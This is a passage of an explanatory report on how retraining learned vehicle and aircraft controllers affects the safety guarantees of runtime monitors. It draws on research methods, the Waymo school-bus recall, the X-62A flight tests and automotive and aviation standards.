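*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*)

The monitor checks the controller's command every tenth of a second. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 45 metres from the wall, when the controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 42.99 metres from the wall and need 40.80 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. The controller then repeats it. After another tenth of a second, the car would be 40.96 metres from the wall and need 41.62 metres to stop, so the monitor blocks the command. The backup applies the brakes instead, and the car stops 2.19 metres from the wall.

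This always works if the car starts in the safe set, because each step keeps it there. The monitor allows a command only after checking that the next state is also in the safe set. If the monitor refuses a command, the car brakes, which reduces its distance from the wall and its stopping distance by the same amount, so the distance from the wall remains at least as large as the stopping distance.

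The argument does not depend on how the controller chose its commands. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that an assured mechanism of this kind guarantees safety with any primary controller, and that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change that controller. The hazard mix does not matter, as with Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a possibly perfect monitor. Monitor coverage of this one hazard is 100% for every model version, as long as the assumptions hold. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against using runtime assurance as a substitute for any confidence in the primary controller.

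### What the proof assumes

A real vehicle never matches its mathematical model exactly, and Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantee is invalid if the difference is significant. In the braking example, small differences are enough to cause a crash. The table assumes that the backup starts braking at the same moment as before.

| Assumption | What happens instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² | A wet road allows only 4 m/s² | Impact at 29 km/h |
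| The brakes act at once | They act 0.3 seconds late | Impact at 22 km/h |
| The obstacle stands still | It moves towards the car at 1 m/s | Impact at 16 km/h |
| The measured distance is right | It is 3 metres too long | Impact at 10 km/h |

Engineers can make the proof more robust by planning for a range of conditions instead of a single value. If the monitor allows for braking as weak as 4 metres per second squared, it requires 50 metres of free road at 72 km/h instead of 40. Allowing for ice, where braking is perhaps 1 metre per second squared, would require 200 metres, and the car could hardly move in traffic. Allowing for a pedestrian who might step out 5 metres ahead at any moment would limit the car to 25 km/h even on a dry road. Developers therefore have to leave out some real conditions, which make up much of the remaining risk.

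The proof also assumes that a stationary car is safe, which is reasonable in front of a wall but not in the middle of a motorway. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre, such as the automatic pull-up that some fighter aircraft use to avoid hitting the ground.

A safe vehicle may still fail to complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that work on such filters has focused mainly on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It examines whether a command still allows the vehicle to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A retrained controller that constantly triggers the backup could fail all three requirements without hitting anything.

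### Controllers that drive near the boundary

In the braking example, an accident requires an assumption to fail when the car has too little distance to spare. If this happens mainly during interventions by the backup, then roughly

accident rate = rate of interventions × probability that an assumption fails badly enough during one

Suppose version 1 of a controller triggers the backup once per 1,000 kilometres and version 2 once per 200 kilometres. If the backup fails once in every 10,000 interventions, the accident rate rises fivefold, from one per 10 million kilometres to one per 2 million, even though the proof is equally valid for both versions.

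Whether a controller that drives closer to the boundary also encounters more violations of an assumption depends on the assumption. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separates conditions that are almost independent of the system, such as the weather, from those that the system strongly influences. Retraining doesn't change how often roads are wet, but it can change whether a wet road causes a crash. At 72 km/h, a car needs 40 metres to stop on the dry road and 50 on the wet road. A car that keeps a 15-metre margin has 55 metres available and stops in time on the wet road, while a car at the boundary has 40 and hits the wall.

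Some violations could also become more frequent. A car that often brakes hard may overheat its brakes, and one that squeezes into small gaps may cause other drivers to swerve or brake in ways the model doesn't allow for. In these cases, both factors in the formula increase.

Retraining may well push a controller towards the boundary, especially if it rewards speed while the monitor prevents the consequences. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) argues that overriding unsafe actions may hide that a controller has forgotten how to behave safely. A new version that no longer brakes for walls would pass every test with the monitor active. This argument does not rest on a measurement. The 2026 shield experiment described earlier shows that outdated assumptions can cause collisions, but not how often a retrained controller would encounter them.

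Developers can easily measure part of this effect. At one intervention per 200 kilometres, 100,000 kilometres of testing yield about 500 interventions, enough to compare two versions. Developers can also log the distance to spare to see how often each version drives near the boundary. But the chance that the backup fails is much harder to estimate because failures are rare.

### A certified region for new parameters

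*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to retrain a network while guaranteeing that it still meets a requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on an existing task. The method starts with a trained network that meets the requirement and looks for a region around its parameters, called a *locally invariant domain*, in which every possible network also meets it. As long as retraining keeps the parameters inside this region, the new version keeps the required performance on the old task, whatever the new data or training method.

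The region is usually a box, with a lowest and a highest permitted value for each parameter. The researchers check a box with *interval bound propagation*. For each test image, they calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit could produce with any parameters from the box. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, every network in the box classifies that image correctly. The method is conservative because it may combine extreme values that no single network could produce together. The researchers enlarge the box with an optimisation procedure designed to keep the worst-case accuracy above the requirement, then certify the result with a final check.

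Retraining then proceeds as usual, except that after each step the program moves any parameter outside its interval to the nearest permitted value, which is called *projection*. If the interval is 0.40 to 0.55 and a training step would set the parameter to 0.62, it becomes 0.55. To protect several old tasks, developers can compute a box of intervals for each task and keep the new parameters where the boxes overlap.

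Because the check uses a finite set of images, the guarantee for future images is probabilistic. For an error rate of at most δ, with a chance β of being wrong, the worst-case error on *N* images must satisfy

worst-case measured error ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2*N*)

With 1,000 images and β = 5%, the deduction is 3.9 percentage points, so a claim of at most 10% errors requires a worst-case measured error of at most 6.1%. For a claim of at most one error in 10,000, this formula requires about 150 million images, even if no errors on those images were possible anywhere in the box. In that case, the 3/*n* rule requires only 30,000. The images must be an independent random sample of the old task's data, so developers can't simply add extra dangerous cases.

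### How much room the region leaves

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on classification tasks, including Split-MNIST, in which a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer learns handwritten digits two at a time. When the network learned two pairs in succession and had to choose among all the digits it had seen, it reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair with the basic method, because the guarantee for the first pair left too little room to learn the second.

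The result improved when the researchers used some data from the second task to decide where the box should be wide. They froze the 82.5% of parameters that seemed least important for the new digits and let the others change. Over 15 runs, accuracy on the second pair averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 percentage points, compared with a best average of 39% without data from the second task. Developers who retrain for a known purpose will usually have such data.

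The extra computing time was modest. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

Most of each larger model stayed fixed during updates. The researchers trained an 18-layer network on the first task of Split-CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and then updated only its final classifier. For hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis, they updated a single linear layer on top of unchanged large language models. They obtained useful lower bounds on accuracy for the old task, but these experiments do not show that the method works when developers retrain an entire large network. Interval bounds become looser as a network gets deeper, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers may end up practically frozen.

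The wording of the requirement also matters for a vehicle, because a limit on total misses doesn't restrict which objects are missed. Suppose the old version misses 50 of 1,000 objects, all of them distant signs, and the certified region guarantees at most 50 misses. A new version that recognises every sign but misses 50 cyclists satisfies the guarantee. Average accuracy is the same, but the hazards are completely different, and the monitor may be much worse at detecting missed cyclists than missed signs. Developers could set a separate limit for each class of object and use only the region where the certified boxes overlap, but each additional limit can leave less room for learning.

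### Certified updates for a controller

Anisimov and colleagues adapted the certified region to controllers that learn by trial and error. Their method requires a function that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe, where an unsafe action is one with any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. For every state with at least one unsafe action, they list the safe actions, then compute a box of parameter values within which the controller always prefers a safe one. Retraining on a new task must keep the parameters inside this box.

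Because the list contains every relevant state, the guarantee for the old task is certain rather than probabilistic, provided that the labels are right and the controller always takes its preferred action. The researchers demonstrated this in two small grid worlds, Frozen Lake (where the agent must avoid holes in the ice) and Poisoned Apple. They compared it with methods that only penalise changes to important parameters, which lost safe behaviour on the old task because a strong enough reward for the new task can outweigh the penalty.

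Dangerous driving is harder to label than holes in the ice, because a car at 72 km/h cannot avoid a hazard in one step, as an agent next to a hole can. If developers labelled only collisions within the next tenth of a second as unsafe, the controller could keep accelerating until it was too late to brake. They would have to label every action that leaves the safe set as unsafe, which would require much the same model of braking as the switch does. A car's speeds and distances are also continuous, so developers would have to divide them into ranges before they could list every state.

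### Calculating how unsafe a retrained controller can be

*Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) bounds a robot's possible safety violations rather than requiring complete safety. The method divides the robot's possible positions and orientations into small cells and calculates, for each cell, every place the robot could reach in one step with the current neural controller. The part of this region outside the safe states is the bound on violations. Retraining penalises the controller for this part, and the program recalculates it after each round.

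The method was tested on a simulated rectangular robot moving between two rooms connected by a corridor. The robot had two state variables for position and one for orientation. Its controllers had two or three hidden layers of 50 units, and the larger ones had about 5,500 parameters. After 50 rounds of retraining, the volume outside the safe states had fallen by 84.6% for a three-layer controller with 5,434 initial cells, by 54.4% for one with 1,046 larger cells, and by 30.9% for a two-layer controller. The robot's dynamics were known and the obstacles did not move.

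None of the three controllers became provably safe. The calculation shows where violations are possible, but not how probable they are. The risk may be negligible if the remaining unsafe region is in a corner the robot never visits, but the robot could be at risk on every trip if the region is in the corridor between the rooms. To derive an accident rate from the volume of the unsafe region, developers would still have to measure how often the new version enters each cell.

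The number of cells also limits the method. Vlantis and colleagues estimated that dividing their three-dimensional space evenly would require at least 14,000 cells, or about 24 per dimension. At the same resolution, a drone with eight state variables would need about 110 billion. Their method uses smaller cells only where necessary, so it needed 50% to 60% fewer cells in two of their cases, but that reduction is far too small to offset the growth from added dimensions.

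### Repairing a learned safety certificate

Engineers can also prove safety with a *barrier function*, which assigns a number to each state. The system cannot reach an unsafe state if this number starts at zero or above, never drops below zero while the controller runs, and is negative in every unsafe state. For the braking car with its monitor, the distance to spare, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), is a barrier function.

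For more complicated systems, researchers train one neural network as the controller and another as its barrier function. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) describes how to correct both when the dynamics are unknown. While the system runs, a monitor records states in which something unsafe happens or the barrier function fails one of its required conditions. The method then retrains both networks on these states.

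The main test used a simulated delivery drone with eight state variables, flying among 1,024 other drones on fixed routes. The drone originally spent 93.99% of its time outside unsafe states. Retraining only on states where it had become unsafe raised this to 96.61%, and adding states where the barrier function violated a condition raised it to as much as 99.13%. The condition that keeps the barrier function from falling too quickly held 45.38% of the time before the repair and up to 91.67% afterwards. The second test used a ship with six state variables, moving among 32 others. Its controller was already almost always safe, so the researchers retrained only the barrier function, which then violated its conditions much less often.

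A barrier function that breaks a rule 8% of the time doesn't prove that a controller is safe. Yu and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee a repaired controller is correct, and that it could even be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend starting with a controller that is already safe at least 90% of the time. The barrier function may still be useful as a warning monitor, since in the examples they plotted it signalled danger before the system became unsafe. But if developers retrain it together with the controller, they have to measure its coverage again.

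### Simple properties and hard perception

All these proofs require someone to specify what the system must do, which is a problem because nobody can write a complete definition of a pedestrian. Supporters of runtime assurance can argue that the monitor doesn't need one, because it can require the car to keep its stopping distance from any solid object, whether that is a person or a parked van. A lidar can measure this distance without classifying the object.

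This reply is convincing for speed limits, boundaries on a map and distances to large obstacles. It is less convincing when the right action depends on what the object is, because the monitor must then include the difficult specification. A monitor that brakes for every solid object will also brake for a drifting plastic bag, and one that ignores small objects may miss a child's arm behind a parked car.

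Certified regions use labelled images instead of a written definition, so developers can require the new version to keep its accuracy on photographs of pedestrians without having to define "pedestrian". But the guarantee depends on what those photographs include. If the old data contained no people in wheelchairs, the certified region gives no protection against failing to recognise them.

He et al. consider it impractical to prove that a car is safe in every scenario on open roads. Such proofs take too much computation and tend to be so conservative that safe systems fail them. The researchers propose using statistics to prove that residual risk is below a chosen limit. They define this risk as an average over scenarios, weighted by a distribution that depends on both the system and its environment. Retraining changes the system, so developers using this method would have to estimate the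 risk again for each new version.

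## Records of deployed and flight-tested systems

In August 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, released new software for its cars. Some of them then began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. The public files on the case show in some detail how the update affected a system already in service. They cover traffic violations, not crashes, and lack most of the numbers needed to calculate residual risk.

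### How an update led cars to pass school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a stop sign attached to its side, is extended. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Waymo explained why its cars had not always stopped.

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this problem in earlier releases. Waymo did not specify whether it had retrained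 a learned model or changed the prediction method in some other way. In either case, the unchanged feature failed because its inputs had changed, so testing it with the old predictions would probably not have revealed the fault.

Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company installed corrected software in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December, by which time all 3,067 affected vehicles had it. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

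A small first stage might not have caught it. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, or roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the rollout. Twelve citations in that distance is one per 1.3 million miles. At that rate, a trial of a million miles would have had an almost even chance of producing no citation at all. (The true rate of events was higher, since the first one led to no citation.)

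Waymo reported that the fault caused no collisions and that the cars' ability to detect and avoid people remained fully functional while they passed a bus. This argument relies on collision avoidance, a second layer of protection, to prevent accidents in the hazardous situations that the update had made more frequent. Waymo gave no figure for how often collision avoidance would succeed. A figure from ordinary driving might be too high, because a child who steps out from in front of a bus is hidden until the last moment.

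### Violations after the correction

Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all its buses. Its lawyers' letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working as intended. But the rollout only began on 5 November, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software.

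The later violations don't have this ambiguity. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received 20 citations by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Fox 7 Austin reported four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, 2026).

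Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the correction helped, because the number of stopped buses that its cars met before or after the rollout is not public. The district had reported an average of 1.5 violations a week in November. There were five in the eight weeks after the rollout, or about 0.6 a week, and Waymo spoke of a "material improvement". But those weeks included the Thanksgiving and winter holidays. If the buses ran in only five of them, the rate was one a week, and chance could easily explain the difference from 1.5.

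At least one of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody crashed.

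The car had stopped correctly, so the November correction may have been working. The human assistant who was supposed to resolve uncertain cases made the mistake. Like a safety monitor's coverage, the assistants' error rate depends on the software. It may rise if a new version handles the obvious buses by itself and refers only the confusing ones to assistants.

"Passing a stopped school bus" is therefore a class of hazardous situation with several causes, and the recall dealt with one of them. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. The August release cannot have caused any that happened before it.

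### The second federal investigation

The violations continued into spring. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that the NTSB looked into another one, on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction had been adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the correction failed, but the regulator said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo completed the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

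A majority of incidents after the correction does not mean that the cars got worse. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas almost a year passed between the correction and the query. Suppose there were 18 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the following 30 school weeks. Then 63% of the incidents would have come after the correction, yet the weekly rate would have halved. The real numbers are not available for this calculation because the regulator marked the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

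Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but part of that period was summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

The company also argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 such citations to drivers in general, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total. Whether that is good depends on Waymo's share of the traffic that meets stopped buses, which is unknown. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second one. Waymo's cars share their software, so one could regard the whole fleet as a single driver who kept reoffending. That seems a little unfair, because the fleet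 drives in hundreds of places at once, but it illustrates the risk that a bad update will introduce the same mistake into every car.

### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo issued two recalls in 2026 for other hazards. In May, it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. In July, it reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. This resembles the school-bus fault, in which not blocking a bus took priority over waiting for it. A car with two sensible protective rules can still become dangerous when an update or an unusual scene changes which rule takes priority.

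Waymo had no software fix ready for the construction zones, so it restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. Such a restriction shrinks the operational design domain and prevents the hazardous situations themselves, so nobody has to know how many of them a monitor would have caught. Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction in November 2025. It wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until Waymo could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News.

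### A fighter aircraft with frequently changed software

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight software. Learned programs first flew it in December 2022, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Within a year of installing the first of these programs, the team used one to fly mock dogfights against a human pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft is stationed, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

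Several layers of protection make this pace possible. Calspan, which worked on the aircraft, explains in *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* that a safety pilot is always on board and can switch the test system off. The aircraft can also disengage that system automatically if it detects unsafe commands. The test system runs alongside the original flight control computer instead of replacing it. This is close to the Simplex architecture, but adds a human who can act if the automatic switch doesn't.

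The team trained the programs in simulation, then flew them to find out how real flight differed. The aircraft has a "safety trip" system that disengages the experimental software, which an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called the key to fast testing. The system let the team update a program after a flight and fly the new version within hours, without running into safety or airworthiness problems.

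These flights test the learned programs. The team would also have to record how often the safety trip disengaged the software, and how often the safety pilot had to act because the trip had not, to find out whether the trip works equally well with each new program. The second number matters most because it is the count of hazardous situations the trip missed. A new program is more likely to change the number of misses when the trip has to prevent a collision with another aircraft in a dogfight than when it enforces a simple limit such as a minimum altitude.

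The X-62A is good evidence that developers can change learned software often if something independent protects the vehicle during tests, but it provides little evidence of how much risk remains. By the 3/*n* rule, even 21 flights without an accident could only show that the accident rate is below about one in seven flights. The number of changed lines doesn't measure the remaining risk either, since retraining need not change any code. Driverless taxis also have no safety pilot on board, so they lack one of the aircraft's layers of protection.

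### What operators publish

When journalists asked about the school buses, Waymo told CBS News that its cars had a fifth as many injury-related crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. These comparisons cover a fleet that had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, under many software versions. They help assess whether the service as a whole is safer than human driving, but they could not have revealed the August fault because it caused no collisions.

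An average crash rate over many software versions can hide a version that crashes more often. Suppose a fleet drives 90 million miles with software that has one injury crash per million miles, then 10 million miles with a version that has three. The total is 120 crashes in 100 million miles, so the published rate rises by only 20%, although the current version's injury crash rate is three times the old one. Publishing a separate rate for each version would solve this for common crashes but not for fatal ones, because a version used for nine weeks covers only about 18 million miles, too few to measure a fatal crash rate reliably.

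No robotaxi operator appears to publish the rate of hazardous situations or the monitor's coverage (the share of those situations it handles) for each software version. Without these figures, a steady crash rate is hard to interpret. One injury crash per million miles could result from ten hazardous situations of which the monitor handles 90%, or from four of which it handles 75%. If an update moved the fleet from the first case to the second, the controller would have improved and the monitor's coverage would have fallen, but the crash rate would be the same.

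Crash counts also omit severity, which is sometimes unfair to the operator. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle, and she had minor injuries. According to Waymo, as quoted by Blad, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a modeled attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo's account doesn't distinguish between the main driving software and a separate monitor, so an outsider can't tell which one braked.

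Regulators have asked for much more detail. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA demanded the exact software version for each school-bus incident, the number of stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered, and every related design change since March 2020. If the encounters could be sorted by version, one could calculate how often each version illegally passed a bus. The agency also requested the values of all measures Waymo uses to assess safety, though it did not mention monitor coverage by name. It sent Waymo a similar list of questions after the Santa Monica collision. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the answers to the questions about software versions, safety measures and design changes are blank.

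## What standards and regulators require when a learned component changes

After the school-bus violations, NHTSA asked Waymo for every related software version and design change. Standards and approval rules apply before a new version goes into service. As of late 2026, none of the main standards or rules for cars, aircraft, machinery or medical devices sets a general numerical limit on the residual risk of a learned component. Under most of them, developers should identify what a change affects and repeat the relevant tests, but they have to recognise for themselves that retraining a controller affects the coverage of an unchanged monitor.

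### ISO/PAS 8800

The most specific document for cars is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a preliminary kind of standard that ISO can issue faster than a full one. It covers learned components that perform a vehicle function or serve as a safety mechanism, so it also applies to a neural-network monitor.

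The introduction, available in ISO's free preview, explains why there is no counterpart to the 10 FIT limit for hardware. Because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching "an acceptably low level of residual risk". Developers instead have to make a safety argument for their own project. They analyse the vehicle's hazards under other standards, such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists as published in 2025.

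*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, no one has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the human to take over.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how developers might derive requirements for a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The vehicle analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the expected number of signs, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance to set the network's requirements. Within 80 metres of a stop sign, the network must detect the sign in 95% of frames. Where there is no stop sign, the probability that the network correctly reports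 none must be above 99% per frame. It must also place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These limits depend on what the rest of the car does with the detections. At ten frames per second, the 99% requirement allows almost six false detections a minute. This may be harmless if the component that decides when to brake waits for several detections of the same sign. If retraining made the false detections occur in consecutive frames, the network could still meet the requirement, but the car could brake for signs that don't exist.

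Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single score, the mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Two versions could both reach 0.90 even if one missed more signs and the other reported more false ones. A monitor might handle these two errors very differently, so the score alone cannot show that the hazard mix is unchanged. Hawkins cautions that developers need to understand how such a score reflects each of the three measures.

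Hawkins reports a requirement to define measures that reduce the risk from AI errors and to argue that they are effective. In the example, a monitor rejects images that are too dark or too noisy before they reach the network, which may trigger a safe state. Developers must also tell the vehicle team about any conditions in which the network does not meet its requirements. The example network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. If a retrained version kept that score only up to 0.4, the vehicle team would need to know, because a monitor that allows driving up to 0.5 would no longer be strict enough.

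For retraining, the preview gives only clause titles. Clause 14.8.3 is titled "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", and clause 14.5 concerns periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the standard recommends using weaknesses found in operation to derive safety requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that developers may have to adjust these requirements while the system is in use. A retrained model may therefore have to meet stricter requirements than its predecessor.

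ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800, which it marked as "to be revised" in February 2026. In March, it abandoned a proposal for a second preliminary specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), and in June it started a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). On 7 October, it registered two projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will refine those requirements for methods such as machine learning. ISO projects often take about three years, so the new requirements may not appear before 2029.

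### Change and operation under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Clause 8 of ISO 26262 Part 8 gives general rules for changes. Before making a change, developers must describe it, list the documents and components it affects, and assess its possible effect on safety. After approving and making the change, they verify the result. The current edition dates from 2018. In October 2024, ISO registered a new edition of the part on production and operation, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2024).

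The change request for a retrained controller might contain only "replace the parameter file", which leaves it unclear how far the analysis should extend. A cautious team would reopen every result that involves the controller, while a less cautious team might rerun only the controller's own tests and still believe it had followed the clause.

Under ISO 21448, developers first set their own acceptance criteria for the vehicle's residual risk. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they then choose tests and validation targets to show that the function meets these criteria, and define a process for monitoring the vehicles in service.

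The acceptance criterion applies to the vehicle's behaviour, so it covers the controller and monitor together, which is how they need to be assessed after retraining. But developers who retrain every month can't drive far enough each time to check a strict criterion, so they have a strong incentive to argue that the old validation still applies to most of the system.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in March 2023, is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving performance. Developers choose *safety performance indicators*, measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case may be false. They must keep the safety case consistent with the vehicle as it changes.

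This approach would suit monitor coverage well. If a safety case claims that the monitor averts 95% of accidents, developers could record how often it misses a hazardous situation and treat a rate above 5% as evidence against the claim. They would keep a separate record for the retrained version. But developers choose the indicators themselves, and could track hazardous situations without measuring the share the monitor misses.

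### UN rules on updates and automated driving

Many countries approve new vehicle types under common UN regulations. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to *Governable Individuals* (2026). Manufacturers need an approved system for managing updates, including a process for deciding whether each update affects a vehicle system that the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new approval or an extension of the old one. The regulation sets no residual-risk target and does not distinguish retraining from other updates. A related engineering standard, ISO 24089, followed in 2023.

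In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the regulation as number 185. Countries that use the forum's regulations have six months after notification to object, so the regulation was not yet in force in October.

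Manufacturers have to show that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk, using a safety case, a safety management system, and monitoring and reporting during operation. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on these than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The forum also prepared a parallel technical regulation for countries outside the UN approval system, including the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world tests among its requirements. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

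A safety case can expose a loss of monitor coverage that a fixed test can miss. A manufacturer might pass the same 100 scenarios with every version while the monitor gradually loses coverage in others. A safety case requires the manufacturer to explain why the present version is safe, and an assessor can ask where the coverage figure came from, but this works only if the assessor thinks to ask. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May 2026 document still listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for the UN group's further work on guidance.

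### Aviation and models that stay fixed in service

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued the current version of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The guidance gives objectives for learned systems that assist people or work with them, but it is not yet definitive. One of its main topics, *AI safety risk mitigation*, deals with the risk that remains because engineers cannot fully explain a model. Possible measures include monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional backup, much as in runtime assurance.

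EASA later responded to the EU AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to individual areas of aviation. Until EASA completes these steps, developers can use the 2024 guidance to prepare for certification, but it does not replace the aviation rules in force.

The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a more detailed process. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft, which covers only supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes models that keep learning in service. Once deployed, a model is "either correct and qualified" or it is not. A retrained version is therefore different software, and its developers must show that it meets the requirements.

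The draft sets no single residual-risk figure for all models. Engineers take the allowed error rate from the aircraft's own safety assessment, as Pai did for the taxiing aircraft. They cannot use the draft for software above assurance level C, the third of five levels of rigour. The two higher levels are for software whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects.

A monitor can help a learned component stay within that limit. Under existing aviation practice, engineers may assign a less demanding assurance level to one part of a system if an independent part also protects against the same failure. They have to check that the two parts do not share development mistakes. That check would not measure how well the monitor handles the errors of a retrained model.

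The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. It planned to publish the document in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The document covers only supervised learning, so it excludes controllers that learn by trial and error, such as the one Terrosi and colleagues trained. EUROCAE expects a separate report in June 2027 on what these controllers would require.

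### General guidance and the Machinery Regulation

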